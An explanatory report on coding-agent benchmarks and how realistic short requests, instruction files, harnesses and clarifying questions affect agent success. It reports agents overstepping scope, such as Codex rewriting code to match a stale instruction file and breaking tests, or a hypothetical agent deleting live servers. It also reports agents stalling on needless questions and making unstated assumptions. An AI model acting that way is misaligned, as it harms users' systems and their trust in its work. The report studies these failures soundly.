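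All three studies gave the agents fairly detailed requests. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model write descriptions for their 138 new tasks, averaging 212 words and including precise specifications. Lulla and colleagues had a model write each request from the actual code change, and Khatri used the pull request description. A file has little to add when the request already contains the important facts. When someone types only seven words, the file may be the only place the rule about status codes is written down, and none of the experiments tests that situation. The studies therefore give no strong reason to expect that adding a file will raise the success rate, but they leave open whether files make very short requests workable.

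Outdated instruction files can also mislead an agent. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the file called for one convention and the existing code used another. For example, a file might call for `print` messages when every module used a logging tool. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Sol then added a feature to each project, and 90.1% of their choices matched the outdated file. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

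Xu and Wu think this happens because the model receives the file as an instruction and the code as tool output. Developers train models to rank instructions above tool output so that malicious text in a web page or file can't redirect them. One sentence in the user's personal instruction file, telling the agent to follow the code where the two disagree, raised the share of choices that matched the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. In these projects, when the file and the code disagreed, the file was always the outdated one. A team that had just adopted a new convention but not yet converted its old code would want the opposite rule.

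An instruction file needs upkeep, sometimes a lot of it. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) is one developer's account of the rules they kept for coding agents. It lists 118 agent failures, nearly all from about six weeks, and the mechanical guardrails added each week. Some of the fixes caused new failures.

### Loops in which one agent prompts another

Some developers have stopped writing most of their requests. Jacobs reports in *Meet "loop engineering"* that Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer who created the agent project OpenClaw, wrote on X in June 2026 that people shouldn't be prompting coding agents any more. "You should be designing loops that prompt your agents," he added. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told CNBC, "I don't write the prompt anymore". He talks to an agent that writes the prompts for Claude.

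A loop is a workflow that repeats without someone typing at each step. Claude Code and Codex have a `/goal` command that keeps an agent working through a task when it would otherwise stop after a reply. Steinberger described a larger version in which Codex maintains his projects, wakes every five minutes and assigns work to several threads. In many loops, a second agent checks the first one's code. Addy Osmani, a director at Google Cloud, recommends this because a model is "way too nice grading its own homework".

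In the server example, a loop might read the crash log overnight, find that empty requests to `/import` cause the failure, and send a coding agent a detailed request about it. The developer types nothing about this bug, but the agent may receive more information than the developer would have given it, because the log contains the exact error and the line where it occurred.

With the loop, the human work comes earlier, when someone has to set the goal, connect the log, choose the schedule and decide what counts as finished. Claire Vo, founder of the software company ChatPRD, compares this setup to designing a job for a new employee. The developer may also prescribe steps at this stage, since a loop that always writes, reviews and tests follows a fixed procedure even if no request mentions one.

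Loops cost more to run because every extra agent makes its own calls to the model. Steinberger calls himself "the man with unlimited tokens", and both he and Cherny work for companies that sell coding agents. Their accounts of how they work are good evidence that experienced developers can stop writing individual requests, but neither account measures how often the unattended work turns out well.

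### What the harness contributes

Much of the human input so far reaches the model through the harness, so it matters how much a good result depends on the harness. The mini-SWE-agent harness is a useful comparison because it gives the model only one tool, which runs commands in `bash`, a standard command line. It has no special tools for searching or editing and does not summarise long histories, so a run ends when its history outgrows the context window. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, reports that mini-SWE-agent's score rose from 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The fuller OpenHands harness reached 77.6% with a model from the same family.

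*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) analysed 9,374 runs that developers submitted to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, from 19 agents that combined eight harnesses with 14 models. All 19 attempted the same 500 tasks, apart from some missing runs. Changing the model inside one harness, SWE-agent, moved the resolution rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. Changing the harness around the same model had a smaller effect, which shrank over three generations of Claude models, from 19.4 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5.

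Each of those gaps compares only two harnesses, which is partly why the middle one looks small. A third harness, from EPAM, resolved 76.8% of tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, 10.2 points above SWE-agent. The gap still shrinks if that result is included, but less smoothly. The teams also ran their agents at different times and submitted one run per task. Strong agents have less room to differ, since 55 of the 500 tasks were not solved by any agent.

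Mehtiyev and Assunção also compared the standing prompts of two of these harnesses. SWE-agent's had 350 characters, while OpenHands' had 5,602 and prescribed an eight-phase workflow. Moving from SWE-agent to OpenHands raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's resolution rate by about 20 points, but Claude 4 Sonnet's by only about 4. The two harnesses also have different tools, so the prompt may not account for the whole difference. Still, this suggests that better models depend less on people to lay out the steps, which supports the claim of minimal prompting in the sense of "no prescribed steps".

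Agents give different results when they repeat the same task, so Liu and Han added a control that most such comparisons lack. They ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent) and reran the same combinations unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, while switching models changed 26%. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code solved 36, 37 and 36 of the 45 tasks in three runs, compared with 37 for mini-SWE-agent and 38 for OpenCode.

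There were exceptions for particular models. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably in part because it did not ask the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which tested three open models in three harnesses on 642 tasks, also found that no harness had a general advantage. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%.

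Elaborate tools did not reliably help agents find the right code, either. In *ContextBench* (2026), developers marked the code that someone would need to read to fix each of 1,136 issues. The researchers then ran five harnesses with GPT-5 on 500 of the issues and compared the code each agent looked at with the marked code. mini-SWE-agent had the best combined score for finding files with marked code and avoiding other files, 0.634, against 0.544 for the next best. But it resolved only 47.2% of the issues, while Prometheus, which searches a graph of the code, resolved the most at 51.2%. The lowest rate among the five was 45.2%.

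The harness has a clearer effect on cost. Liu and Han found that with GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per task as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in tasks solved. With Claude Opus 5.5, the cost difference was under 10%. Vats and Golev (2026) found in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* that tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, although success rates for the same model differed by 0 to 8 points.

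*Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (Lynch, 2026) takes nearly the opposite view of where the problem lies. Lynch, a software developer, argues that models have improved while agents, his term for what this report calls the harness, have stayed bad and become the bottleneck. He describes OpenCode splitting a feature of about 1,500 lines into ten subtasks and doing them one at a time, although they could have run in parallel. He says agents don't hand routine work to cheaper models, and they present their plans so badly that he stopped reading them. One evening he started a long task and went to bed. Two minutes later the agent stopped to ask what to name a branch, and it waited all night for the answer.

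Lynch's complaints are compatible with the benchmark results because they concern things that a resolution rate doesn't measure, such as an agent taking an hour over work it could have finished in ten minutes, or writing a plan that was painful to read. Vats and Golev similarly count the turns in which an agent does nothing as a burden on the user, who has to wait. A harness may therefore add little to the chance of a correct repair but still determine much of the user's work.

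The branch question also shows how hard it is to divide blame between the model and the harness. Lynch attributes it to the agent and does not name the model. OpenAI treats a similar tendency in GPT-6.2 Astra as a trait of the model, but its remedy is standing instructions, which a harness maker could include by default. The harness can also greatly affect success when it controls what the model remembers, as it did in GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3.

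### Model, product or user's effort

GitHub worded its claim as one about the model, GPT-5. Testing it would mean giving GPT-5 short requests in a bare harness such as mini-SWE-agent, with no instruction file or human help. The comparisons above suggest that strong models lose little in a bare harness, but their agents worked from full issue descriptions. The comparisons therefore support the claim that the model can plan its own work, but don't test whether it can manage without the details in those descriptions.

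A Copilot customer is more likely to take the claim as being about the product, which includes thousands of tokens of standing text that the vendor wrote and the customer doesn't need to know about. This saves customers work, because one company's effort serves them all. But the claim could stop being true when the vendor edits that text, even if the model stays the same. Liu and Han cite a finding that popular harnesses ship more than two releases a day. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, argues for this reason that people credit the model with results that belong to the harness and environment as a whole.

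The answer also depends on how many tasks share the preparation. If a team gives agents hundreds of tasks a month in one project, an hour spent on an instruction file soon becomes negligible per task, and seven-word requests may accurately reflect the team's effort. A freelancer with one bug to fix in an unfamiliar project would spend longer writing the file than adding a sentence about the status code to the request, so the longer request takes less work overall.

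## How scores change when the request says less

SWE-bench usually gives an agent a more detailed request than a developer would type. This matters because any argument from the score to GitHub's claim first assumes that the benchmark's request resembles what a user would write. The people who built these benchmarks chose or added the extra information on purpose, because an automatic test grades an agent fairly only if the agent could have worked out what the test checks.

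### Why benchmark builders want detailed requests

OpenAI found a task in the original SWE-bench that shows the problem. A user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library for Python, reported that a function accepted a setting called `copy` but ignored it, and asked whether they had missed something. An agent given this report must decide whether the behaviour is a bug and, if so, whether to make the setting work, remove it, or warn people that it does nothing. The maintainers chose the warning, and the hidden test checks for their exact wording, including its two version numbers. They settled that wording in a pull request discussion that the agent never sees, so even a sensible repair would almost certainly fail the test.

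OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified by screening out tasks like this one. Reviewers rated each issue for vagueness, and each set of tests for unfairness, on a scale from 0 to 3. The best result for GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the screened one. Its success rate also rose within each band of difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones. The doubling doesn't isolate the effect of vague requests, though, because the screening also removed tasks with unfair tests and the final selection had a larger share of easy repairs.

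OpenAI's reviewers had flagged 38.3% of tasks as vague. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team behind Agentless, a simple repair system, inspected a smaller and easier subset of 300 tasks and judged that 10.0% lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact message.

OpenAI discarded vague tasks, whereas Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) added the missing detail in *SWE-Bench Pro*. Their benchmark has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Its reference solutions average 107.4 lines across 4.1 files, which is closer than SWE-bench to the "large implementations" that GitHub described. Real issues for work of this size are often incomplete because developers settle the details over long exchanges with screenshots and links. The team collected what they could find into a problem statement, then added a list of requirements based on what the hidden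 tests check. For some tasks, they also added an interface that names the functions and classes the tests call.

One task is to add Google Books as a fallback source of book data for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The problem statement explains why this would help and what success would look like. The requirements include the name of the function the agent must write, the exact web address for storing the data, and an instruction to log a warning and skip any book for which Google returns more than one match. These details contain no solution code, but they describe much of what the tests will check. A developer who asked for Google Books support in one sentence would leave the agent to work out all of them.

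Deng and colleagues also ran two models with the problem statement alone, capping runs at 50 turns and $2 per task. The success rate of GPT-5, the model in GitHub's claim, fell by about two thirds, from 25.9% to 8.4%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drops to the tests, which accept only a narrow set of the solutions an agent can submit when it has fewer constraints. That is probably right for many of the failures, since an agent can't know what name the tests expect for a function that doesn't exist yet. But the experiment doesn't show how often the tests rejected an acceptable solution from GPT-5 and how often GPT-5 built the wrong thing.

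*Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats solving an original issue and solving a curated specification as separate conditions, and recommends that benchmark reports state the source and date of any added requirements. Some newer benchmarks start from real sessions with coding agents but still end up with curated specifications. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a system that collects the requirements a user revealed over several related interactions and merges them into one self-contained text, which makes grading possible but was not written by any user.

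Extra information has not made the tests entirely fair, either. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) looked for tasks whose tests enforce details that the task never states. Their judges, meant as a cheaper alternative to expert review, flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks that people had audited, the judges caught 89% of the bad ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. Aggarwal and Hu then had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the offending tests and regraded 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best Verified submissions, and 61% passed. Some of those solutions could still be wrong, because the model may have loosened the tests too far. DeepSWE, the software engineering benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1%, has a milder form of the same problem. *TestJack* (2026) found that 29 of DeepSWE's 113 prompts leave out at least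 one behaviour that most of the models that solved the task also skipped.

Published scores therefore contain two opposing errors. Tests that check unstated details understate agents' ability. Unusually complete requests overstate how well agents would do with ordinary ones, and this is the error that matters for "minimal prompting".

### What people leave out

To measure how far benchmark requests differ from real ones, Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. The real requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions. They divided the content of bug requests into the problem, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the fault, the environment (such as the operating system and software versions) and anything else, and the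 content of feature requests into the feature, the motivation and anything else. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 assigned the content to these categories. Human checkers reviewed a sample of its assignments for the real requests and found 93.2% fully appropriate.

The table shows the share of requests that contained each kind of information.

| Information in the request | Real requests | Benchmark requests |
|---|---|---|
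| Bugs: desired behaviour | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Bugs: steps to reproduce | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| Bugs: environment | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Bugs: anything else | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Features: motivation | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| Features: anything else | 29.6% | 53.4% |

Almost every request, real or benchmark, stated the problem. But 88% of the real requests gave only the problem, or the problem plus a miscellaneous extra such as a link or a date, compared with 7% of the benchmark requests. Kim and colleagues give the example "Server crashes on empty input, fix it". Most real requests were also casual in tone (87%), while 94% of the benchmark requests were formal.

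The 88% figure covers only requests that a person wrote. The researchers began with 1,589 opening requests for new code or debugging and discarded 871. A language model had written 542 of these, usually as a plan that Claude Code drew up for the user to approve, and a tool had inserted or wrapped 273. A user who has an agent write a plan first probably gives the coding agent much more than a bare problem statement. The study also counted only the first message of each session, so it misses anything the user explained later.

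### The same tasks with less information

To measure how missing information affects scores, Kim and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of benchmark tasks to resemble the real requests, leaving the code and hidden tests unchanged. They used only tasks whose descriptions covered every category of information, so that they could later remove one category at a time. This gave them 403 tasks, including 101 bug reports to which they added environment details from the test machine. A quality check removed 22, leaving 192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests.

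They sorted the original sentences into the categories without changing them, then had GPT-5.4 rephrase the result in the casual, imperative style of real users while keeping code, file paths and error messages intact. Each task got one version, and the mix of versions matched the proportions found in the real requests. In 278 tasks the agent received only the problem, and in 103 it received the problem plus the miscellaneous extras. One request, for the web framework Django, reads in full: "Add a `skip-checks` option to the `runserver` command."

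Seven models attempted the original and rewritten tasks three times each in the bare mini-SWE-agent harness. The table gives the share of tasks each model resolved and the change in percentage points.

| Model | Original request | Realistic request | Change, all tasks | Change, bug fixes | Change, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 | −10.4 | −5.5 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 | −9.2 | −4.1 |
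| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 | −11.8 | −4.2 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 | −9.4 | −6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 | −10.2 | −0.5 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 | −5.2 | −2.8 |

All seven models scored lower on the shorter requests. The average loss was 6.4 points, or 13.6% of a model's original successes. Models lost 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests. Six of the seven also cost about 6% more to run and took slightly more steps. The agents apparently searched a little harder for the missing information, but this did not make up for what the requests left out.

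When requests contained less information, the strongest and weakest models lost a similar share of their successes, so the gap between them shrank from 19.8 points to 15.8. Earlier comparisons of harnesses suggested that newer models depend less on people to lay out the steps. Nothing in this experiment suggests that they also depend less on people to supply the facts, although the range of models is narrow.

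The order of the models changed somewhat. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing Qwen3.7 Plus, which costs about two and a half times as much per task. Kim and colleagues report a statistically significant shift of 3.7 points between these two, counting a task as solved when at least two of three runs solved it. On the plain averages in the table, the shift is 1.5 points and the two models finish half a point apart, so which one came second should matter little to a buyer.

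### Which details matter

The average loss could have come from the missing facts, the shorter text or the change of tone. To separate these possible causes, Kim and colleagues ran four of the models, two from DeepSeek and two from MiMo, on further versions of the same tasks. They first changed only the style, keeping all the information. Then they removed one category of information after another and recorded the effect of each removal.

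| Change to the request | Average effect, in points | Statistically significant loss in |
|---|---|---|
| Bug reports rewritten in a casual style | 0.0 | None of the four models |
| Feature requests rewritten in a casual style | −1.8 | None |
| Bug reports without extras, environment details and reproduction steps | −1.8 | None |
| Bug reports that then also lose the desired behaviour | −8.0 | All four |
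| Feature requests without the motivation | −3.4 | One |

For bugs, nearly all of the loss came from removing the desired behaviour, which lowered each model's score by 7.1 to 8.9 points. Removing the environment details improved one model, MiMo V2.5, by 6.2 points on the researchers' two-out-of-three count. The effect of the desired behaviour didn't depend on the order of removal. When the researchers added it to five combinations of the other categories for the two DeepSeek models, the success rate rose in all ten comparisons, by 6.4 to 10.4 points, and seven of the gains were significant.

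The server bug suggests why. An agent that knows that empty requests crash `/import` can send one and watch the crash, so it hardly needs the steps to reproduce it. It can also look up the software versions on the machine where it is working. But it can't find out which of the two possible repairs the developer wants unless the project's code or documents happen to show this. That preference is the desired behaviour, which 95% of real bug requests leave out.

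Feature requests lose less in this respect because they already state what the user wants. The Django example is in a sense a complete instruction, although it doesn't specify what should happen to the checks in every situation. Kim and colleagues give the same explanation for the smaller effect of motivation, which was significant only for DeepSeek V4 Flash (7.1 points) and ranged from 1.8 to 2.8 points for the other models.

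The experiment also separates the effect of missing information from the effect of length. The rewritten requests averaged 1,417 characters, close to the 1,427 of the real ones. Requests in four public benchmarks averaged between 1,672 and 2,776 characters, so the rewritten requests were only about 15% shorter than the shortest of those averages. Real requests can be long without describing much of what the user wants, since people often paste in error messages. Scores were 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when bug reports gave the problem and the desired behaviour than when they gave the problem and miscellaneous extras. A developer who wants to type as little as possible would do best to use those few words to describe the result they expect.

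### What the loss does and does not measure

A 6.4-point fall could mean that the agents wrote worse code, or that they wrote acceptable code that the tests did not expect. Both repairs to the server are reasonable when the request leaves out the desired behaviour, but a hidden test written for the 400 response fails one of them. If the developer wanted the 400 response, the agent's wrong guess is a real failure, and the developer will have to intervene. If either repair would have been acceptable, the benchmark has recorded a failure that no user would notice. Unlike Aggarwal and Hu, Kim and colleagues did not loosen the tests, so their figure includes both kinds of failure.

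Other features of the design probably make the loss look smaller than it would be in practice. For tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, the researchers merged the added requirements into the description before sorting it into categories. In a feature request, many of those requirements probably counted as part of the feature and so stayed in the shortest version. The agents also still received the interface, where a task had one, as a separate document. GPT-5 lost 17.5 points in Deng and colleagues' experiment, while no model lost more than 8.0 in Kim and colleagues', partly because Deng and colleagues removed the function names that the tests call and Kim and colleagues left them in. The models and tasks also differed, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

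The choice of tasks may exaggerate the loss. Only about a third of the benchmark problems had enough detail for the experiment, and shortening the others would presumably do less harm. A quarter of the benchmark's bug reports, for example, already omit the desired behaviour. The selected tasks were also harder than the rest. DeepSeek V4 Pro resolved 53.9% of them in their original form, compared with 63.0% of the others.

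The results provide little evidence about long projects, because agents had at most 100 steps and could not ask the user anything. Kim and colleagues considered including DeepSWE, whose tasks are longer, but only 19 of its 113 tasks had the necessary information. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved none of those 19 even with the full description, so a shorter request could not have lowered its score.

The most serious gap for GitHub's claim is that the seven models tested did not include GPT-5, GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5. If GPT-5 had lost the same share of its successes as the seven did (between 10.3% and 16.2%), its 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified would have fallen to between 63% and 67%. This estimate is rough because Verified consists mostly of bug fixes, where scores fell most, but has fewer fully described tasks than the RealSWE selection. A score in that range would still be high, but on roughly 10%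 to 16% of the tasks GPT-5 solved with a full issue, someone typing a short request would have had to add a sentence or fix the result.

### Other tests that use realistic requests

In *Saving SWE-Bench*, Garg, Steenhoek and Huang similarly rewrote existing benchmark tasks to resemble user requests, using patterns from real developers' interactions with agents. According to Kim and colleagues, those rewrites change several properties of a request at once, so a fall in the score can't be traced to any one of them. An agent might fail because the rewritten request no longer states the desired behaviour, omits a function name or has a different tone. RealSWE's breakdown suggests that tone would contribute little. In either study, the size of the gap depends on how much the rewriting removes, and deleting function names should lower scores more than keeping them.

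CursorBench uses real requests without rewriting them. Cursor's engineers use its coding agent on their own work, and the company records which request produced which piece of finished code. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that each record supplies a real request and a solution that somebody accepted. The requests are deliberately short, and AI agents grade the results because fixed tests would reject many valid answers to a vague request. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a customer story about Cursor, one task consists of the word "fix" and a stack trace (the list of code locations that a program prints when it crashes). The developer typed only one word, but the stack trace gave the agent the error and the line where it occurred. Under RealSWE's scheme, this request contains only a problem.

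Jain writes that the builders of public benchmarks either penalise correct alternatives or "append synthetic requirements to remove underspecification", and that neither approach gives an accurate picture. He also says that CursorBench's rankings follow users' experience in the live product more closely than public rankings do. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the tasks are private. Epoch AI also publishes the scores, but copies them from Cursor's leaderboard. Anthropic calls Cursor "an unusually neutral judge" because it supports every major model, but also notes that Cursor has models of its own.

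Unlike RealSWE, CursorBench has scores for models released since September 2026. The table shows some of the results Cursor listed for version 4.1 on 1 December 2026, at each model's lowest and highest listed effort settings. Effort is how much reasoning the model does before it answers.

| Model | Score, lowest effort | Cost per task | Score, highest effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
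| Gemini 4 Neon | 45.5% | $1.26 | 65.4% | $10.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 53.4% | $4.26 | 61.3% | $48.11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.7% | $1.43 | 58.1% | $11.88 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31.8% | $0.44 | 54.4% | $8.63 |
| Grok 4.7 | 31.5% | $2.73 | 48.6% | $10.19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.0% | $0.98 | 40.9% | $7.60 |

The best of these models failed about a third of the tasks, but its score doesn't show how much of that failure came from vague requests. The tasks are also long, involve several files and draw on private code, and version 4.0 added new long problems, some of them about understanding the user's intent. Cursor would have to rerun the same tasks with complete descriptions to measure a gap like RealSWE's, and its leaderboard shows no such version. Comparing a model's CursorBench and SWE-bench scores doesn't measure that gap either, because the tasks, graders and harness differ as well as the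 requests. A claim about short requests should also state the effort setting, because in the table GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18 points higher at the top setting than at the bottom one, at almost eight times the cost.

Two tests from late 2026 let the request develop over a conversation. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents incomplete requests for new software, based on paid freelance jobs, and let them question a simulated client before starting. GPT-6 Astra completed 67% of the jobs and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 60%. These scores measure what the models can do after asking for the missing details, not how well they work from a vague request alone.

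In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) replayed 89 recorded sessions with new agents and a simulated user who reveals requirements roughly as the original user did. Which of the five models ranked first depended on how the users specified and developed what they wanted. When 16 developers replayed their own sessions, 14 changed their ranking of the models. If that holds more widely, a single ranking based on complete issues would point many developers to the wrong model for the way they write requests.

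## Whether agents ask, guess or overstep when instructions are incomplete

Premise 2 of the argument from GPT-5's score to GitHub's claim was that an agent either fills any gap in a request as the user would wish or asks about it. Kim and colleagues' experiment tested only how agents fill gaps, because the agents had nobody to ask. Testing the whole premise requires recording what agents do when they meet a gap, as well as whether their code passes.

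### Five responses to a gap

An agent that lacks a fact can respond in at least five ways:

- Infer: find the answer in the project's code or documents.
- Assume and say so: choose an interpretation, carry on, and tell the user what it chose.
- Ask: put a question to the user before doing the work that depends on the answer.
- Stop: end the run without making the change or asking anything.
- Overstep: act on something the user did not authorise, or do more to it than the request requires.

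An agent can also make an assumption without saying so, which looks the same to the user as not noticing a gap in the instructions. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, puts both in one category.

These responses are harder to tell apart than the list suggests. When fixing the server that crashes on an empty request to `/import`, the agent may find that older parts of the project reject faulty requests with a 400, while newer parts accept them and report that nothing happened. Copying either pattern counts as inference because the code supports it, but the agent is still guessing which one the developer prefers.

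*ClarEval* (2026) tests how coding agents handle ambiguity. In one example, the request is to "organize" a list of records. GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting and, if so, in which direction. CodeLlama-70B replied with code "to sort the list of dictionaries by ID in ascending order". The benchmark marked this as a failure, although CodeLlama-70B had stated the order it chose and a user who wanted another one could easily correct it.

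Agents can also ask unnecessary questions. Lynch's agent waited all night to learn what to name a branch, which it could have decided itself. An agent can also stop without asking anything, for example by listing the files it would delete and ending the run without adding "Shall I delete these?" That suits a user who wanted to check the list first, but a user who wanted the files deleted has to start again.

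Overstepping is hardest to judge when the request doesn't define its scope. Suppose a developer types "clean up the old servers" at a company with four machines that have been off since spring and three that run an outdated operating system but still serve customers. Both groups are old, so an agent that deletes the three running servers has followed a natural reading of the request, but it may have taken the company's product offline. An agent that deletes the four unused machines along with their backup disks has also arguably overstepped, although some developers would consider the disks part of the job.

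### Working out what the request leaves out

*SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents infer missing requirements when they work alone. It has 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java projects. Agents receive the original issues, which average 301 words, longer than a typical SWE-bench issue.

The researchers first interviewed ten experienced software engineers about what information they need before coding and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. The interviews gave them six categories of missing information, including the intended behaviour, the project's naming conventions and the exact meaning of its data. AI agents then compared each issue with the project, the developers' merged change and its tests, and listed the requirements the issue left unstated. Two of the researchers reviewed every item. The tasks averaged 4.53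 unstated requirements each, with a maximum of eight.

One issue from OpenRefine, a data-cleaning tool, reports that importing tab-separated files strips spaces from the ends of values even when the user has turned that off. The issue doesn't mention comma-separated files, which pass through related code, but a fix must not change how they are handled.

Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode with six models each, twice per task. On average the agents resolved 31.5% of tasks. The best pairing, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. GPT-5.6 Sol read the record of each failed run and assigned the failure to the earliest stage at which the agent went wrong. Misunderstood requirements were the largest group of failures in most of the 18 pairings, and accounted for 24.5% to 46.0% of all runs. Coding mistakes accounted for 7.4% to 37.4%, and poor planning for 5.5% to 17.8%. GPT-5.6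 Sol's labels matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled cases.

These shares probably overstate how many runs would have succeeded with a fuller request. A run in which the agent both missed a requirement and introduced a bug counts only as a requirement failure. The researchers also derived the unstated requirements partly from the finished change, so some may be decisions the developers made while writing it, which an agent could not have found in the earlier code. Still, the agents missed much of the kind of information that can usually be found in a project. Codex picked up only 42.0% of the points about code structure and naming, and 41.9% of those about the meaning of data.

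### Noticing that something is missing

An agent has to realise that it can't infer the answer before it can ask. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could tell complete requests from incomplete ones. They had GPT-4o shorten the issues in SWE-bench Verified, keeping specific terms but removing most of the detail. Agents in the OpenHands harness were randomly given either the original or the shortened issue and could question a simulated user. Their instructions ranged from a neutral statement that they could ask if anything was unclear to a statement that asking was critical to success.

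In the table, "missed" is the share of shortened issues on which the agent asked no questions, and "needless" is the share of complete issues on which it asked a question.

| Model | Missed, neutral | Needless, neutral | Missed, strong | Needless, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 97% | 0% | 66% | 6% |
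| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |

When agents were more strongly encouraged to ask questions, only Claude Sonnet 4 both missed fewer incomplete issues and asked about fewer complete ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 began to ask about complete issues as well, and Llama asked about nearly everything. Qwen 3 Coder, which was about as good as Claude Sonnet 4 at SWE-bench tasks, never asked. The researchers counted only questions in an agent's first three turns, so an agent that studied the code before asking a later question would count as having failed to notice the missing information.

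Agents seem to ask rarely in everyday use as well. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites an analysis of recorded coding sessions in which agents sought clarification only 1–2% of the time. That figure doesn't show how often they should have asked.

One remedy is to have separate agents detect missing information and write the code. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) built such a system. Using Claude Sonnet 4.5 in OpenHands, the system resolved 69.4% of tasks based on shortened SWE-bench Verified issues, compared with 61.2% for a standard single agent. It asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

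*CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that models often fail to ask necessary questions, both under Edwards and Schuster's approach and when simply told to ask. Its tests covered four newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and allowed every method five questions. *CONTRA* scored highest with all four on a measure that rewards necessary questions and penalises unnecessary ones. It also beat the ordinary Claude Code and OpenHands harnesses. Its developers ran the comparison, but the result suggests that agents still had trouble deciding when to ask in late 2026.

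### How much an answer helps

In another experiment, Vijayvargiya and colleagues made asking compulsory. They tested each model with the full issue, with the shortened issue alone, and with the shortened issue plus a simulated user. GPT-4o played the user and had the full issue and a list of the files to change. If asked about anything else, it replied that it didn't have the information.

All six models solved significantly more tasks when they could ask questions, by up to 74% in relative terms, but none matched its own result on the full issues. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its full-issue performance, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 up to 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%. Real users may see smaller gains, because GPT-4o removed code snippets and error messages that people often paste into a request.

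The quality of the questions mattered more than the number. The two Claude Sonnet models usually read the code first and then asked about what they couldn't learn from it, averaging about four questions per task. Qwen 3 Coder started asking immediately and asked six, some about details it could have looked up. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about implementation details that someone reporting a bug wouldn't know. Llama asked vague questions such as "Are there any existing workarounds?" and learned little from the answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* proposes training agents to ask better questions by rewarding those that narrow down what the user wants.

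Models sometimes solved a shortened issue without asking because they already knew what had been left out. Qwen 3 Coder filled in some of the missing facts from its own knowledge, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that the benchmark's public code may have leaked into some models' training data. An agent working on a company's private code would not have this advantage.

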